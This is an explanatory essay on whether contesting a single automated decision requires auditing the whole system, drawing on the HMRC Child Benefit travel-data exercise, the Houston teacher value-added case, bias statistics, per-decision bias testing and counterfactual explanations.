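# Whether Reviewing One Automated Decision Means Auditing the Whole System

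## Automated decisions and the two ways of reviewing them

An automated decision is a decision about a person made by software, or by an official or employee relying on its output. Lenders decide on loans this way, employers screen job applicants, and public bodies decide claims for benefits and residence. The software can be quite simple. In *AI and Public Law*, the UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales (2025) counted even a computerised decision tree that leads an official through a case in stages as automated decision-making. Other software is far more complex, such as learned models, which find patterns in records of past cases and apply rules that nobody wrote down.

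A person who gets a refusal may want the decision reviewed, and there are two ways to do that. Individual review means checking whether this one decision was correct and lawful. A system audit means examining how the system works and performs across many cases. The system is everything that produces the decisions: the data, rules or model, thresholds, software, and the people and procedures around them. The two reviews can reach different results, because a system with a good overall record still makes some wrong decisions and a badly built one can make many correct ones. The dispute is over whether anyone can review a single decision properly without also auditing the system.

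Definitions of an automated decision differ on how much human involvement they allow. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) keeps its strictest rules for decisions that software makes alone. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) also includes decisions that a person bases on the software's output "in whole or in part". The wider definition is safer because an official who is free to ignore the software may follow it anyway. *Judicial Review Evidence in the Era of the Digital State* (Tomlinson, Sheridan and Harkens, 2020) cites research showing that people tend to favour computerised outputs.

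### From application to letter

One example is an application to the EU Settlement Scheme, through which EU citizens could stay in the UK after Brexit. As Tomlinson and colleagues described it, the applicant proves their identity with a phone app and completes the application on a government website. Software sends the applicant's name, date of birth and national insurance number to the benefits department and the tax authority, where a "Citizen Matching Layer" searches existing databases for records of that person. The matches go back to the Home Office, whose "business logic" determines whether they show a continuous period of residence. The result is a pass, a partial pass or a fail. Anyone who doesn't get a full pass has to send more evidence to a caseworker, without learning what the matching found.

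Other systems add a score and a threshold before the result, and many end with a letter. An error can occur at any of these stages. The number of people it affects depends more on the type of error than on the stage.

When a system has no way to correct data entry errors, the harm extends beyond the one applicant whose date of birth was mistyped to everyone with a wrong record. *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), a notice from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, describes this problem in Helios, a system that the Home Office switched on at the UK border in October 2024. Staff could no longer amend wrong records themselves. They had no dedicated channel for reporting errors and were told to leave personal information out of any report, which made it almost impossible to identify whose record needed fixing. In the first ten days, they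 sent 87 correction requests to a team that could no longer act on them.

Most of the later stages are very well documented in one British case, an anti-fraud exercise at HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit. The fullest account is *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, which matched them against airline passenger records and returned the names of people who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or longer. HMRC then suspended their payments and wrote to ask for proof that they lived in the UK. This process required a matching routine and a cut-off, but no learned model.

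A pilot in 2024 went well, with 61 per cent of the 3,656 enquiries ending in a finding that the claimant was ineligible. In the first full rollout, from August to October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries. Its chief executive later told Parliament that about 14,400 of these claimants were eligible and about 9,300 were not (Marks, 2026). The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* puts the number of eligible families whose payments HMRC stopped at over 8,000, while The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* puts it at more than 17,000. These figures presumably count different things.

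The matching was weak from the start. Airline records show that somebody meant to travel, so a cancelled trip can look like emigration. That mistake affects individual families, but a gap in the data's coverage affects a whole group. *HMRC 'must learn lessons' from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (Dunton, 2026) reported that the records showed only the outward journey for people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through the Republic. HMRC sent enquiries to 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, and according to Marks, 744 of them were eligible. That is 90 per cent, compared with about 61 per cent for the exercise as a whole.

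A wrong rule affects everyone it applies to. Universal Credit, the UK's main means-tested benefit, gets data on employees' earnings automatically from HMRC, and Mears (2024), in *You reap what you code*, blames its design for breaches of the rule of law that a better design would have avoided. Sophie Howes, writing about research by the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a British charity, calls the faults "design features rather than bugs". If that is right, the software works as its builders intended, and a search for malfunctions would find nothing. Harm from a learned model is harder to locate. Skewed training data may lead it to mark down some groups but not others, and Sales warns that the bias may stay hidden until the system has made enough decisions to reveal a pattern.

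A score depends on both data about one person and weightings applied to everyone. The Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix, another of the systems that Tomlinson and colleagues describe, scored crime reports, combined them with appearances in an intelligence database and partner agencies' risk assessments, and graded people red, amber or green. A false intelligence entry affects one person's score, while a bad weighting affects everyone's, though it will mostly change the colour for people near a boundary.

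Much the same is true of thresholds, which an organisation can change without noticing. In the Child Benefit pilot, the Home Office searched for absences over the previous 12 months, but in the rollout it searched over five years. Nobody had planned the change, and HMRC found out only after the rollout had begun, because the proportion of claimants with a match had stayed about the same. An auditor who looked only at the match rate would also have missed the change.

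In the pilot, experienced staff checked the matches against payroll records for signs of a job in the UK, which removed 12 per cent of them before any payments stopped. For the rollout, HMRC had temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process, after the suspension. One careless check in the pilot would have harmed one family, but moving the check exposed every eligible claimant it would have cleared to a loss of payments.

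The letter itself can cause a valid claim to be refused if it is too hard to answer. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, and for travellers to the European Economic Area it replaced a six-page letter with a 14-page one containing over 70 questions. In a related complaint, CPAG says Universal Credit claimants often get too little information about how officials or software decided an award, or how to dispute it.

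Cobbe and colleagues would add stages that applicants never see. Their scheme begins with commissioning, when an organisation defines the problem, assesses the likely impact and buys what it needs. They argue that faults often start outside the model, and the Child Benefit exercise supports this. HMRC staff moved the payroll check and lengthened the letter after a workshop in May 2025, with no formal risk assessment and no single senior official accountable for the exercise.

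### What a reviewer may do and what a reviewer can see

In a merits appeal the reviewer decides the case afresh on its facts, while in judicial review a court checks whether a public body acted lawfully, without retaking the decision. Under Australian law, according to *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021), a merits reviewer can therefore substitute a new decision, but a court can only order the original decision-maker to decide again. Child Benefit claimants could ask HMRC to reconsider and could then appeal. Around 300 had sought reconsideration by the end of April 2026, which partly explains why the count of ineligible claimants fell from 9,600 in February to 9,300 in July.

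The distinction between merits appeals and judicial review corresponds only loosely to the distinction between individual review and system audit. In judicial review, judges usually examine the process behind one decision, and Sales observes that the Administrative Court has no formal procedure for grouping claims that share an algorithm. Customers of a private firm generally cannot use judicial review. They may have a right under Article 22(3) of the GDPR to contest a decision that software took alone, but the article does not specify how far that right extends. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics and found no consensus on what contestability is, though the submitters agreed that its purpose was to protect individuals. Some legal writers it surveys would let people challenge the entire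 decision-making process as well as the final decision.

How much a reviewer can find out also depends on their access to the system. Black-box access lets them see inputs and outputs but not the inner workings, while white-box access lets them inspect the code, model parameters, data and documentation. A refused applicant often has less than either, knowing only their own output and sometimes none of the inputs. Tomlinson and colleagues note, for example, that people whom English and Welsh councils assess with predictive software supply nothing themselves and first encounter the system after it has produced a result.

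A reviewer with white-box access may still not understand the system. Tomlinson and colleagues, following the researcher Jenna Burrell, distinguish three kinds of opacity. Intentional opacity is deliberate secrecy, as when a supplier is protecting a product or an agency fears that people will game the system. Illiterate opacity is the inability of most people, including judges, to read code. Intrinsic opacity is complexity that even experts, including the system's own designers, cannot understand. A court can order disclosure to overcome secrecy, and a hired expert can read code for a judge, but there is no remedy as straightforward for intrinsic opacity.

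Cobbe and colleagues add a simpler kind, "unwitting opacity", where nobody thought to keep the relevant records. The Settlement Scheme had much the same problem: the Home Office did not retain the automated checks, so an auditor could not later work out how a given decision was made. The Child Benefit exercise was hardly opaque in the technical senses, since anyone can understand a 12-week cut-off. But people outside could not see that the search period had changed and that a check had moved.

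### Must a claimant prove that the entire system is flawed?

In 2020 Tomlinson and colleagues asked whether a court will require "proof that the entire system is flawed" if all the decisions rest on "a single central logic". They thought that such a requirement would strongly protect government against claimants who already face difficulties. Sales repeated the question almost word for word in November 2025. He did not settle it either, but he suggested that courts could make an authority explain its system once there are signs of systemic problems.

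The missing word may mean nothing, but real systems are often less unified than the phrase implies. The Child Benefit system correctly picked out some 9,300 ineligible people, but it was wrong nine times in ten for claimants in Northern Ireland. Rather than argue that the whole system was flawed, a claimant from Belfast would surely do better to show that the data missed return journeys across the land border. That fault lies in one part of the system and affects a definite group of people. English law has a demanding test for attacks on a whole system. In the *Detention Action* case of 2015, the Court of Appeal held that judges must look at "the full run of cases" and that a claimant must show more than the possibility of aberrant decisions. But that test is for people who say the system itself is unfair, and a parent who wants her own payments back is not obviously saying so.

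Some of the difficulty comes from confusing three claims: that a reviewer must examine the whole system to find a fault, to prove it, or to remedy it.

Individual cases expose some faults in an automated system more readily than others. HMRC had known since before the pilot that a booking does not prove a departure, but the number of eligible families caught by the exercise came out in October 2025 through individual cases. Claimants rang HMRC in growing numbers, and The Detail and the Guardian ran stories about bookings that families had never used. HMRC discovered the five-year search period internally, however, and it is hard to see how one claimant could have established it from her own letter. Discrimination is also often hard to establish from a single case, which is why Lyons and colleagues think an auditing programme may suit it better than individual appeals.

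To get her money back, a parent only had to show that she lived in the UK, and from the autumn HMRC let people confirm this by telephone without further documents. If she had asked a court to declare the use of airline data unlawful, she would have needed evidence of how the matching worked, and probably of how often it went wrong.

HMRC reinstated and backdated the payments of people it found eligible, apologised, and by April 2026 had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants. To protect future claimants, it also had to change the system. From March 2026 it went back to checking payroll records first, left out Northern Ireland claimants travelling to Ireland, added sea and rail crossings to the data, and gave people a month to prove their eligibility before suspending payments. Those changes did not help families who had already gone without the money the previous October. Courts face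 a further problem, according to Sales, because a ruling that one automated decision was unlawful may imply that many past ones were too. He would like judges to find orders that give the authority time to repair a generally effective system without having to scrap it.

There are roughly three positions on whether reviewing an automated decision requires examining the whole system. The first is that it does, because nobody can judge a decision apart from the shared data and logic that produced it. The second is that reviewing the outcome is enough, since a reviewer who has the facts and the law can say whether this person should have had the benefit or the loan, whatever happened inside the software. The third is that decision-makers and courts should review the single case while auditors or an expert body, such as the algorithm commission Sales has suggested, examine the system. Both groups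 would draw on the kind of records that Cobbe and colleagues want organisations to keep from the start.

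## The case for examining the whole system

Supporters of whole-system review argue that because software applies the same rule to everyone, a reviewer must examine that rule to know whether a refusal had good reasons. They add that some faults are differences between groups of cases, so a reviewer cannot find them by looking at a single case. And when a reviewer corrects one decision, the organisation goes on applying the same rule to the next applicant. On this argument, individual review can correct mistakes, but it cannot establish that the organisation decided properly.

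### Reasons that lie in a shared rule

A large organisation rarely makes a decision in one place. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, divides decision-making among agenda setters, who choose the goals, rulemakers, who turn the goals into criteria, and adjudicators, who apply the criteria to particular people. Written criteria can leave adjudicators some discretion. Some speed limit laws, for example, presume that anyone driving faster is driving unsafely but let a judge excuse a driver in an emergency. Software leaves no such discretion, because automated assessment is "utterly rule-like" and somebody has to settle in advance which facts will count and how. Choosing a model or a threshold is therefore a kind of rulemaking, and much of the decision is made before anyone applies.

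Rulemakers have traditionally guarded against bad results in unusual cases in two ways. They read the rule beforehand and try to imagine where it will go wrong, and they let adjudicators depart from it. Strandburg thinks both safeguards weaken when nobody can follow how a learned model works. A judge cannot sensibly depart from a recommended sentence without knowing what went into it, even though an official can apply a drink-driving limit without knowing the reason for the number.

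Someone reviewing a single automated refusal is in much the same position as that judge. If an applicant explains that she earned little last year because she was ill, a reviewer who has only her score can't tell whether the score already accounts for that, so he may count the illness twice or not at all. He could avoid this problem by ignoring the score and deciding afresh, but then he would no longer be checking the automated decision.

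The rule in the software may also differ from the rule in the law. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) describes a Colorado benefits system that used more than 900 rules the state had never put out for public comment. The system ended public health insurance for breast cancer patients under income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised, and it required staff to ask applicants whether they were "beggars". American law had separate procedures for individual hearings and public rulemaking, and *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) identifies a general problem with automated systems of this kind, which combine the two.

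However, the Colorado example is weaker evidence for a full audit than it first looks. A patient with a competent lawyer could have shown that the limit in her own case had no legal basis, without reading the other 900 rules. An audit would have been more useful for finding the errors that affected everyone else.

A rule can also be lawful and correctly coded but still bad. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, gives the example of a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. The coach treats everyone alike, so a runner who checks her own result will find that he followed the rule. She needs to ask why anyone would use that rule. US law often requires governments to have a rational answer. Private firms mostly have no such duty, on the theory that competition will drive out those with foolish criteria.

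Gillis and Simons (2019) take this line of thought furthest in *Explanation < Justification*, which is mainly about private firms. They imagine a driver who is paralysed in a crash and asks why it happened. The investigator's report describes the forces acting on the wheel studs. This may be accurate, but the driver wanted to know why the wheel came off when the manufacturer had serviced the car a month earlier. Gillis and Simons think a firm makes the same sort of mistake when it explains its model to a person it has refused. The firm should instead justify its choices to a regulator with the power to act: what to predict, which data to train the model on and which features to include.

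Strandburg uses pretrial release to show how much can depend on the choice of what to predict. A judge wants to know whether the defendant will commit a serious crime, but the available data may record arrests for any crime, which the system would then predict instead. Even a perfect explanation of one defendant's score would not correct that substitution.

Gillis and Simons also fear that explanations distract people. They imagine a Facebook tool that lets users change their recorded gender, location or likes and watch their News Feed change. They think many users would feel that Facebook had explained itself, even though it had given no reason for ranking posts by engagement. This is a guess, and people who saw their feed change with their race might just as easily start asking harder questions. A bigger limitation is that Gillis and Simons are asking how a democracy should hold institutions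 to account, and a family can win back its Child Benefit without that kind of accountability.

### Faults that show only across many cases

The argument is stronger for discrimination. Suppose a lender has two groups of 1,000 applicants, and refuses 30 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other. A refused person in the first group has a letter, a copy of her own data and possibly a score. None of these contains the other group's refusal rate, or even her own group's. Even with an excellent lawyer and full documents on her own case, she could still be unaware of the gap. This is why Gillis and Simons think concerns about bias call for "systematic and aggregate analysis" of the whole procedure.

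Someone with all 2,000 records can see the gap, but must still ask whether chance could have produced it. The usual yardstick is the standard error of the gap, which measures how much the gap would vary from one batch of applicants to another through luck alone:

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups. With rates of 0.30 and 0.20 and n people in each group, the formula reduces to √(0.37/n). Dividing the gap of 0.10 by that figure gives the last column below.

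| People per group | Refusals | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 and 10 | 8.6 points | 1.2 |
| 150 | 45 and 30 | 5.0 points | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 300 and 200 | 1.9 points | 5.2 |

Statisticians commonly look for a gap of at least two standard errors. If both groups had the same chance of refusal, luck would produce a gap that large, in one direction or the other, about one time in twenty. With 50 people per group, luck would produce a gap as large as the one observed about one time in four, so it is weak evidence of a real difference. With 1,000 per group, it would do so less than once in a million. The observed gap equals two standard errors when n is 4 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01, or 148 people per group.

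So an auditor needs enough cases, as well as access to them. An employer that sees 50 applicants from each group in a year can review every file and still not know whether it has a problem. Smaller gaps are even harder to detect. Distinguishing refusal rates of 25 and 20 per cent would take about 560 people per group. A small organisation may well learn more by examining the decision rule than by comparing outcomes.

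Even a gap too large to be due to chance doesn't prove unlawful discrimination. The lender might refuse 40 per cent of people with short credit histories and 10 per cent of people with long ones, in both groups. If two-thirds of the first group and one-third of the second have short histories, the overall refusal rates would be 30 and 20 per cent, even though the lender treats people with the same history alike. Whether it should use credit history at all would still depend on how well a short history predicts default and whether some other criterion would work as well with a smaller gap.

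If these were job applicants, the figures would also pass the four-fifths rule, which Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, calls the dominant US legal test for adverse impact. A system passes if the less successful group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the other group's. Here the rates are 70 and 80 per cent, a ratio of 87.5 per cent. An auditor could therefore be almost certain that the gap is real and still report that the system had passed.

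Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, regards every such measure as at best a sign that the wider system may be discriminating. He points out that a neutral-looking criterion such as income can count as discriminatory where some groups have much more trouble getting well-paid work. But he is just as wary of a clean result. A random number generator would pass an audit that only compares groups. Firms that sell hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows none of them has let outsiders test whether the products predict job performance.

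### What a test on a single file can find

An obvious objection to all this counting is that a reviewer could change one thing in a single applicant's file and run it again to see whether the result changes. Narayanan cites a case where this worked very well. Journalists testing Retorio, a tool that scores video interviews, digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a video, and the same candidate got a much higher score. They could see that something was wrong without testing a thousand applicants, which raises the question of whether a reviewer could test for the effect of sex or race in the same way.

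In August 2026, Barach, an independent researcher, published a method for testing whether protected attributes changed a decision. The reviewer takes a candidate's file and resets the protected attributes, such as sex, race and age over 40, to the values of the more successful group, leaving qualifications unchanged. The reviewer then submits both versions to the scoring system and subtracts the second score from the first. If the two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the protected attributes changed the decision. One rejected candidate in Barach's data scored 28.1 but would have scored 66.3 and advanced with the attributes reset.

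Barach argues for working this way because a candidate contests her own rejection, and she cannot learn from a group statistic whether that rejection was one of the unfair ones. The test doesn't require the code either. Black-box access is enough if the reviewer has the candidate's file, knows the threshold and can submit altered files to the scorer. An employer or a regulator could arrange that fairly easily, since each decision takes only two scores, but a refused candidate usually has no way to query the scorer and may not know the threshold.

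The test also relies more on other people's cases than it seems to. To choose the reset values, the reviewer must know which group does better, which requires the results of many applicants. Barach calculates how many points each attribute took away by fitting a simplified model to the system's scores. The results are approximate. For the candidate who scored 28.1, the model attributes about 21.5 points to sex, age and race, while the actual shift was 38.

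Barach tried the method on two public datasets, using scoring models he had trained with the protected attributes left in. One was Adult, a set of US census records in which an income above $50,000 stood in for a successful application. The protected attributes changed 8.0 per cent of the decisions, but led to the candidate's rejection in only 0.9 per cent. The size of the shift identified the changed decisions with a score of 0.963, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This score is less impressive than it sounds, because Barach defined a biased decision as one that his own test would reverse. The more useful finding is that reviewing the 5 per cent of decisions with the largest shifts caught 55 per cent of the harmed candidates, against 6 per cent for a random 5 per cent. But ranking the decisions requires running the test on all of them, which amounts to auditing the whole system.

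The test's main weakness is its handling of proxies, the apparently neutral features that vary with a protected attribute. Barach left education and weekly working hours unchanged because he classed them as merit, but both correlate with the protected attributes. When he corrected every decision the test had flagged, women's selection rate rose from 8 per cent of men's to 45 per cent, still far below the four-fifths threshold. The second dataset came from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. The share of favourable results differed by 27 percentage points between Black and white defendants, but resetting race moved Black defendants' scores by only 1.2 points on average. The rest of the gap came from other features, such as age and previous offences, and the test could not show whether those were fair grounds or proxies for race.

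The lender with the credit histories is the clearest example of this. If a reviewer changes the group on any applicant's file, the score won't move, because the lender never uses that information, but the 10-point gap remains. A single-file test can prove that a system used a protected attribute against someone, but a negative result doesn't clear the system or the decision.

### One case corrected, the rule unchanged

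The oldest version of the argument is about volume and predates learned models by decades. In *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974), the American lawyer Jerry Mashaw examined welfare claims, which agencies decide in enormous numbers. He argued that hearings and appeals could not by themselves keep such a system accurate, and that treating claimants fairly also required management, through quality control across all decisions.

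Suppose a faulty rule wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them appeal and 40 win. The other 960 are still without their money, and the rule will keep wrongly refusing claimants. The 80 per cent success rate also doesn't show how often the agency gets things wrong, because the people who appealed chose to do so and may have had unusually strong cases or more help than the others.

Engstrom and Ho (2019), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose a check that avoids this problem. An agency would have officials decide a random sample of cases by hand, then compare their results with the software's. Since nobody chooses to be in the sample, the comparison is evidence about all the cases. It assumes that the officials' decisions are a reliable standard. If officials make the same mistakes as the software, or follow the same bad policy, the two sets of results will agree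 and the comparison won't show that anything is wrong.

Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar who works on online speech, made a similar argument about social media in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022). Platforms remove posts on a scale that no court could match, and she thinks picturing each removal as a small trial with a right of appeal is misleading. The choices that matter most come earlier, when a company designs its filters, sets its priorities and decides how to staff the work. A user who wins an appeal gets one post back, but the filter keeps removing others like it. The comparison with benefits or loans is limited, because losing a post usually matters less than losing an income, and so a certain rate of error is easier to accept on a platform than in a benefits office.

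Individual complaints can also lead to a change in the rule, but somebody has to trace them back to it. Complaints helped to expose the Child Benefit errors, and Calo and Citron describe a similar case in Arkansas, where in 2016 the state replaced nurses' assessments of disabled people with an algorithm that set their hours of home care. One amputee lost hours because the record said, accurately, that the person had "no foot problems". Tracing such cases back to the algorithm took a lawsuit, in which officials admitted that they didn't know how the system worked and had missed errors that the plaintiffs had found. A federal court then barred the state from using the algorithm.

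### The Houston teachers' scores

In most of these examples, a reviewer could at least correct the one case. A dispute over teachers' jobs in Houston, Texas, raised the possibility that correcting one person's case would require reopening everyone else's. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), by magistrate judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, gives the details.

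From 2011 the Houston school district rated its teachers partly on "value added", meaning how much their students' standardised test results had improved. For the first few years student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal. In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract, and aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. It bought the scores from a software company, SAS, whose system was called EVAAS.

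The software compared the average growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, the same kind of ratio as in the table above. The district used this ratio to sort teachers into five bands. A value between −1 and 1 meant no detectable difference from the average, and anything under −2 put a teacher in the lowest band, "well below". With a standard error of 2, a teacher whose result was 4 points under the average would get −2.00 and be rated "below", but at 4.02 points under she would get −2.01 and be rated "well below". The teachers' expert, Rothstein, saw no meaningful difference between −1.99 and −2.01.

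A teacher who doubted her score could do little about it. SAS treated its code and methods as trade secrets and withheld them even from the district, which neither checked the scores nor paid anyone else to. Teachers got a general description of the method, a list of the students linked to them, and the share of each student's teaching that the district had credited to them. The court noted that errors could come from anything from a data-entry mistake to a bug in the code. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. Rothstein could not reproduce them either, although he had far more access to the code than a teacher would get.

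The district had published an explanation of why it couldn't recalculate one teacher's score. Any new analysis would have to cover the entire district, which would mean paying for the whole job again and might change every other teacher's report. Smith was troubled that cost should come before accuracy, but he was more worried about the system's "house-of-cards fragility". As he put it, "the accuracy of one score hinges upon the accuracy of all", so a teacher could not verify her own score without the data behind everyone's.

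For example, suppose five teachers' students improved by 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 points, an average of 5. If the 3 was a mistake and should have been an 8, the average rises to 6, and the other four teachers each lose a point relative to it, although nothing about their students has changed. In a comparison covering all of Texas, one correction would presumably barely move the average, so the house of cards may be too strong an image. But the district used scores to two decimal places, and Smith pointed out that a hundredth of a point could change a rating.

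The same problem arises wherever a score is relative, for instance when an employer interviews only the top 20 candidates and moving one person into that group pushes another out. It doesn't arise with a fixed rule, which is why HMRC could correct one family's travel record without affecting anyone else's Child Benefit.

The legal argument relied on an older case about drug tests. In 1982 a federal appeals court had overturned the dismissal of two air traffic controllers because their urine samples no longer existed and they could not have them tested independently. The court in Houston held that teachers were likewise entitled to test their scores. The comparison is imperfect, because a second laboratory can test a urine sample without knowing anything about anyone else, while a teacher's score cannot be checked in isolation. Smith did not order SAS to disclose its secrets. He wrote that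 if a public body makes such serious decisions with secret algorithms that deny people a fair process, the remedy is to overturn the policy.

This case offers limited support for system audits, because the teachers lost every claim that attacked the system itself. Smith used "accurate" to mean only that SAS had correctly applied its own method to the right data with properly working software. To challenge whether the scores measured good teaching, the teachers had to show that using them was irrational. They couldn't, since the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". Their claims that the system was too vague and that it denied them equal protection also failed. The surviving claim concerned a teacher's ability to check her own score, and it extended to the whole system only because of how SAS had built the scores.

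This was also not a final judgment. Smith had refused the district's request to end the case without a trial, and the two sides settled in October 2017. According to the union's press release, reprinted in Ravitch's *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (2017), the district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss any teacher who had no independent way to test or challenge them. The district had ended its contract with SAS the year before. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement effectively ended such dismissals in Houston because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

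## The case for reviewing the individual outcome

The one claim that survived in Houston was about a teacher's chance to check her own score. Supporters of individual review think most people who are refused also want the right answer in their own case, whatever happens to the system. On this view, an organisation owes each person a correct decision and a hearing, however accurate its system is on average.

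### A hearing, whatever the average

A claimant who meets every condition in the statute has a legal right to the money, even if the benefits office that wrongly refused the claim decides 97 per cent of claims correctly. An auditor might call that a good record, and it may well be better than the office's record when clerks made the decisions, but the office's success with other people is no reason to withhold this claimant's money.

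The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron adds an argument about dignity in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011). Applying a rule to a person is different from deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a crumbling house, because the person has her own view and can explain herself. Officials respect her dignity by listening to that view and answering it. For Waldron, this is part of what the rule of law means, so she has a claim to a hearing even if she is going to lose.

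A process can achieve accuracy or dignity without the other. An agency that silently corrected its own records would give people accurate decisions but no hearing, and an official could listen courteously to someone and still get the law wrong. The dignity argument is also hard to test, since no count of errors could refute it, and it doesn't establish how much of a hearing someone should get over, say, a rejected credit card application.

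American law has required some hearings of this kind since *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their payments. HMRC, by contrast, suspended Child Benefit first and asked for proof afterwards.

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, apply the same reasoning to AI, including decisions by private firms. They observe that recent American proposals concentrate on governing whole systems in advance, and they want individuals to have a right to contest decisions as well. One existing scheme they study is the Fair Credit Billing Act, which lets American cardholders dispute a charge. A customer who writes within 60 days of the bill can withhold the disputed amount while the card company investigates, and the company has at most 90 days to correct the bill or explain why it thinks the charge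 is right. Nobody has to inspect the payment network, partly because the question is only whether the customer bought the item at that price.

### Deciding the case afresh

In a merits appeal, how the first decision-maker reached the result matters little because the reviewer's decision replaces it. Tribunals have always worked this way with human officials, whose minds they cannot inspect. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the US Supreme Court said that a trial court should not have let lawyers question a cabinet secretary about his reasoning. Supporters of individual review see no reason to demand more of software. The Chicago law professor Aziz Huq, otherwise a critic of this position, gives it some support in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), where he finds the differences between human and machine decisions less sharp than they first appear.

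A benefit might pay £100 a week plus £50 for each child, minus 55p for every pound the claimant earns above £200. A mother of three earns £300. Her file lists only two children, so the software works out £100 + £100 − £55 and awards her £145. On appeal she produces three birth certificates and her payslips. The tribunal reads the regulations, works out £100 + £150 − £55, and gets £195. She has been underpaid by £50 a week, so after six months the office owes her £1,300. The tribunal needed arithmetic and a few documents, but no technical knowledge.

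The method also works for some faults in the software itself. Suppose the file is correct but a programmer set the earnings limit at £150 instead of £200. The software deducts £82.50 and awards £167.50, while the tribunal still calculates £195. The tribunal corrects the woman's award, possibly without realising that the same error affects every claimant earning more than £150. But the benefit is decided weekly, so unless somebody also fixes the code, the software may underpay her again the following week.

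The reviewer does have to start again. Lyons and colleagues ask whether a review by an algorithm would produce the same result, and it would if the file still had the wrong number of children. So would a review by a caseworker who only reread the screen. Huq retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil in which an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

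### Where there is no right answer to compare

Recalculation works because the regulations fix what the claimant should have received. Many automated decisions have no such answer. A lender might refuse an applicant because its model gives her a 30 per cent chance of default. If she had got the loan and repaid it, the estimate could still have been right, since it implies that 70 out of every 100 such borrowers repay. Because the lender refused her, nobody will find out whether she would have repaid. A reviewer can correct her recorded income and form his own view of the risk, but he has nothing to check his estimate or the model's against.

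In 2020 the organisation behind the International Baccalaureate, a school-leaving qualification, cancelled its final exams because of the pandemic and estimated the grades of 175,000 students from coursework, earlier exam results and data about their schools. Huq's Psyche essay *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* notes that students could not appeal against the predictive part of the grade. It isn't obvious what such an appeal could have decided, since an examiner could re-mark a student's coursework but had no final exam to mark.

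Discretionary decisions are similarly hard to review individually. An employer who interviews 20 of 400 applicants usually has no legal duty to pick the best 20, so a rejected candidate can't show that she was entitled to an interview. When a tax authority chooses people to investigate, it has not yet made a finding against them that a reviewer could reverse. Reviewing one outcome also can't address a gap between two groups of applicants, for the reasons that supporters of system audits give. And a reviewer sees only disputed decisions, so misses nearly all the mistakes in people's favour.

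Merits tribunals decide some questions about the future, such as whether a prisoner is safe to release, by forming their own judgment on the evidence. This gives the prisoner a hearing, but it is much less certain to produce a better prediction.

### Counterfactual explanations

Someone who can't show that a prediction was wrong may still want to know what counted against her. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a way to tell her without anyone having to understand the model. A counterfactual explanation states how a person's data would have had to differ for the result to change. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant whose income is £30,000 and tells her that it would have accepted her if her income had been £45,000. They thought such statements could help people understand a decision, contest it or get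 a better result next time.

A program finds the statement by searching. It tries altered versions of the applicant's file, looking for one that gets the result she wanted while staying as close as possible to the original. In symbols, it looks for the altered file x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real file, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered file, and y′ is the output the applicant wanted. The first term is large when f(x′) is far from y′, and the second is large when the altered file differs a lot from the real one. The weight λ sets how much the first term counts, and the program raises it until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The three researchers suggest calculating the distance d by dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies between people, then adding up the results. Otherwise a £1 change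 in income would count as much as a year of age. This measure also tends to favour altered files that change only a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

A lender might score applicants by subtracting twice their debts from their income, both in thousands of pounds, and require a score of at least 20. An applicant with an income of 30 and debts of 10 scores 10. She would have passed with an income of 40 or with debts of 5. The explanation gives whichever change is smaller relative to how much that figure typically varies. If incomes typically vary by 8 and debts by 2, the change in income counts as 10 ÷ 8, or 1.25, and the change in debt as 5 ÷ 2, or 2.5, so the explanation is that she needed to earn £40,000. But if debts typically vary by 5, the change in debt counts as only 1, and the explanation is that she needed to owe £5,000.

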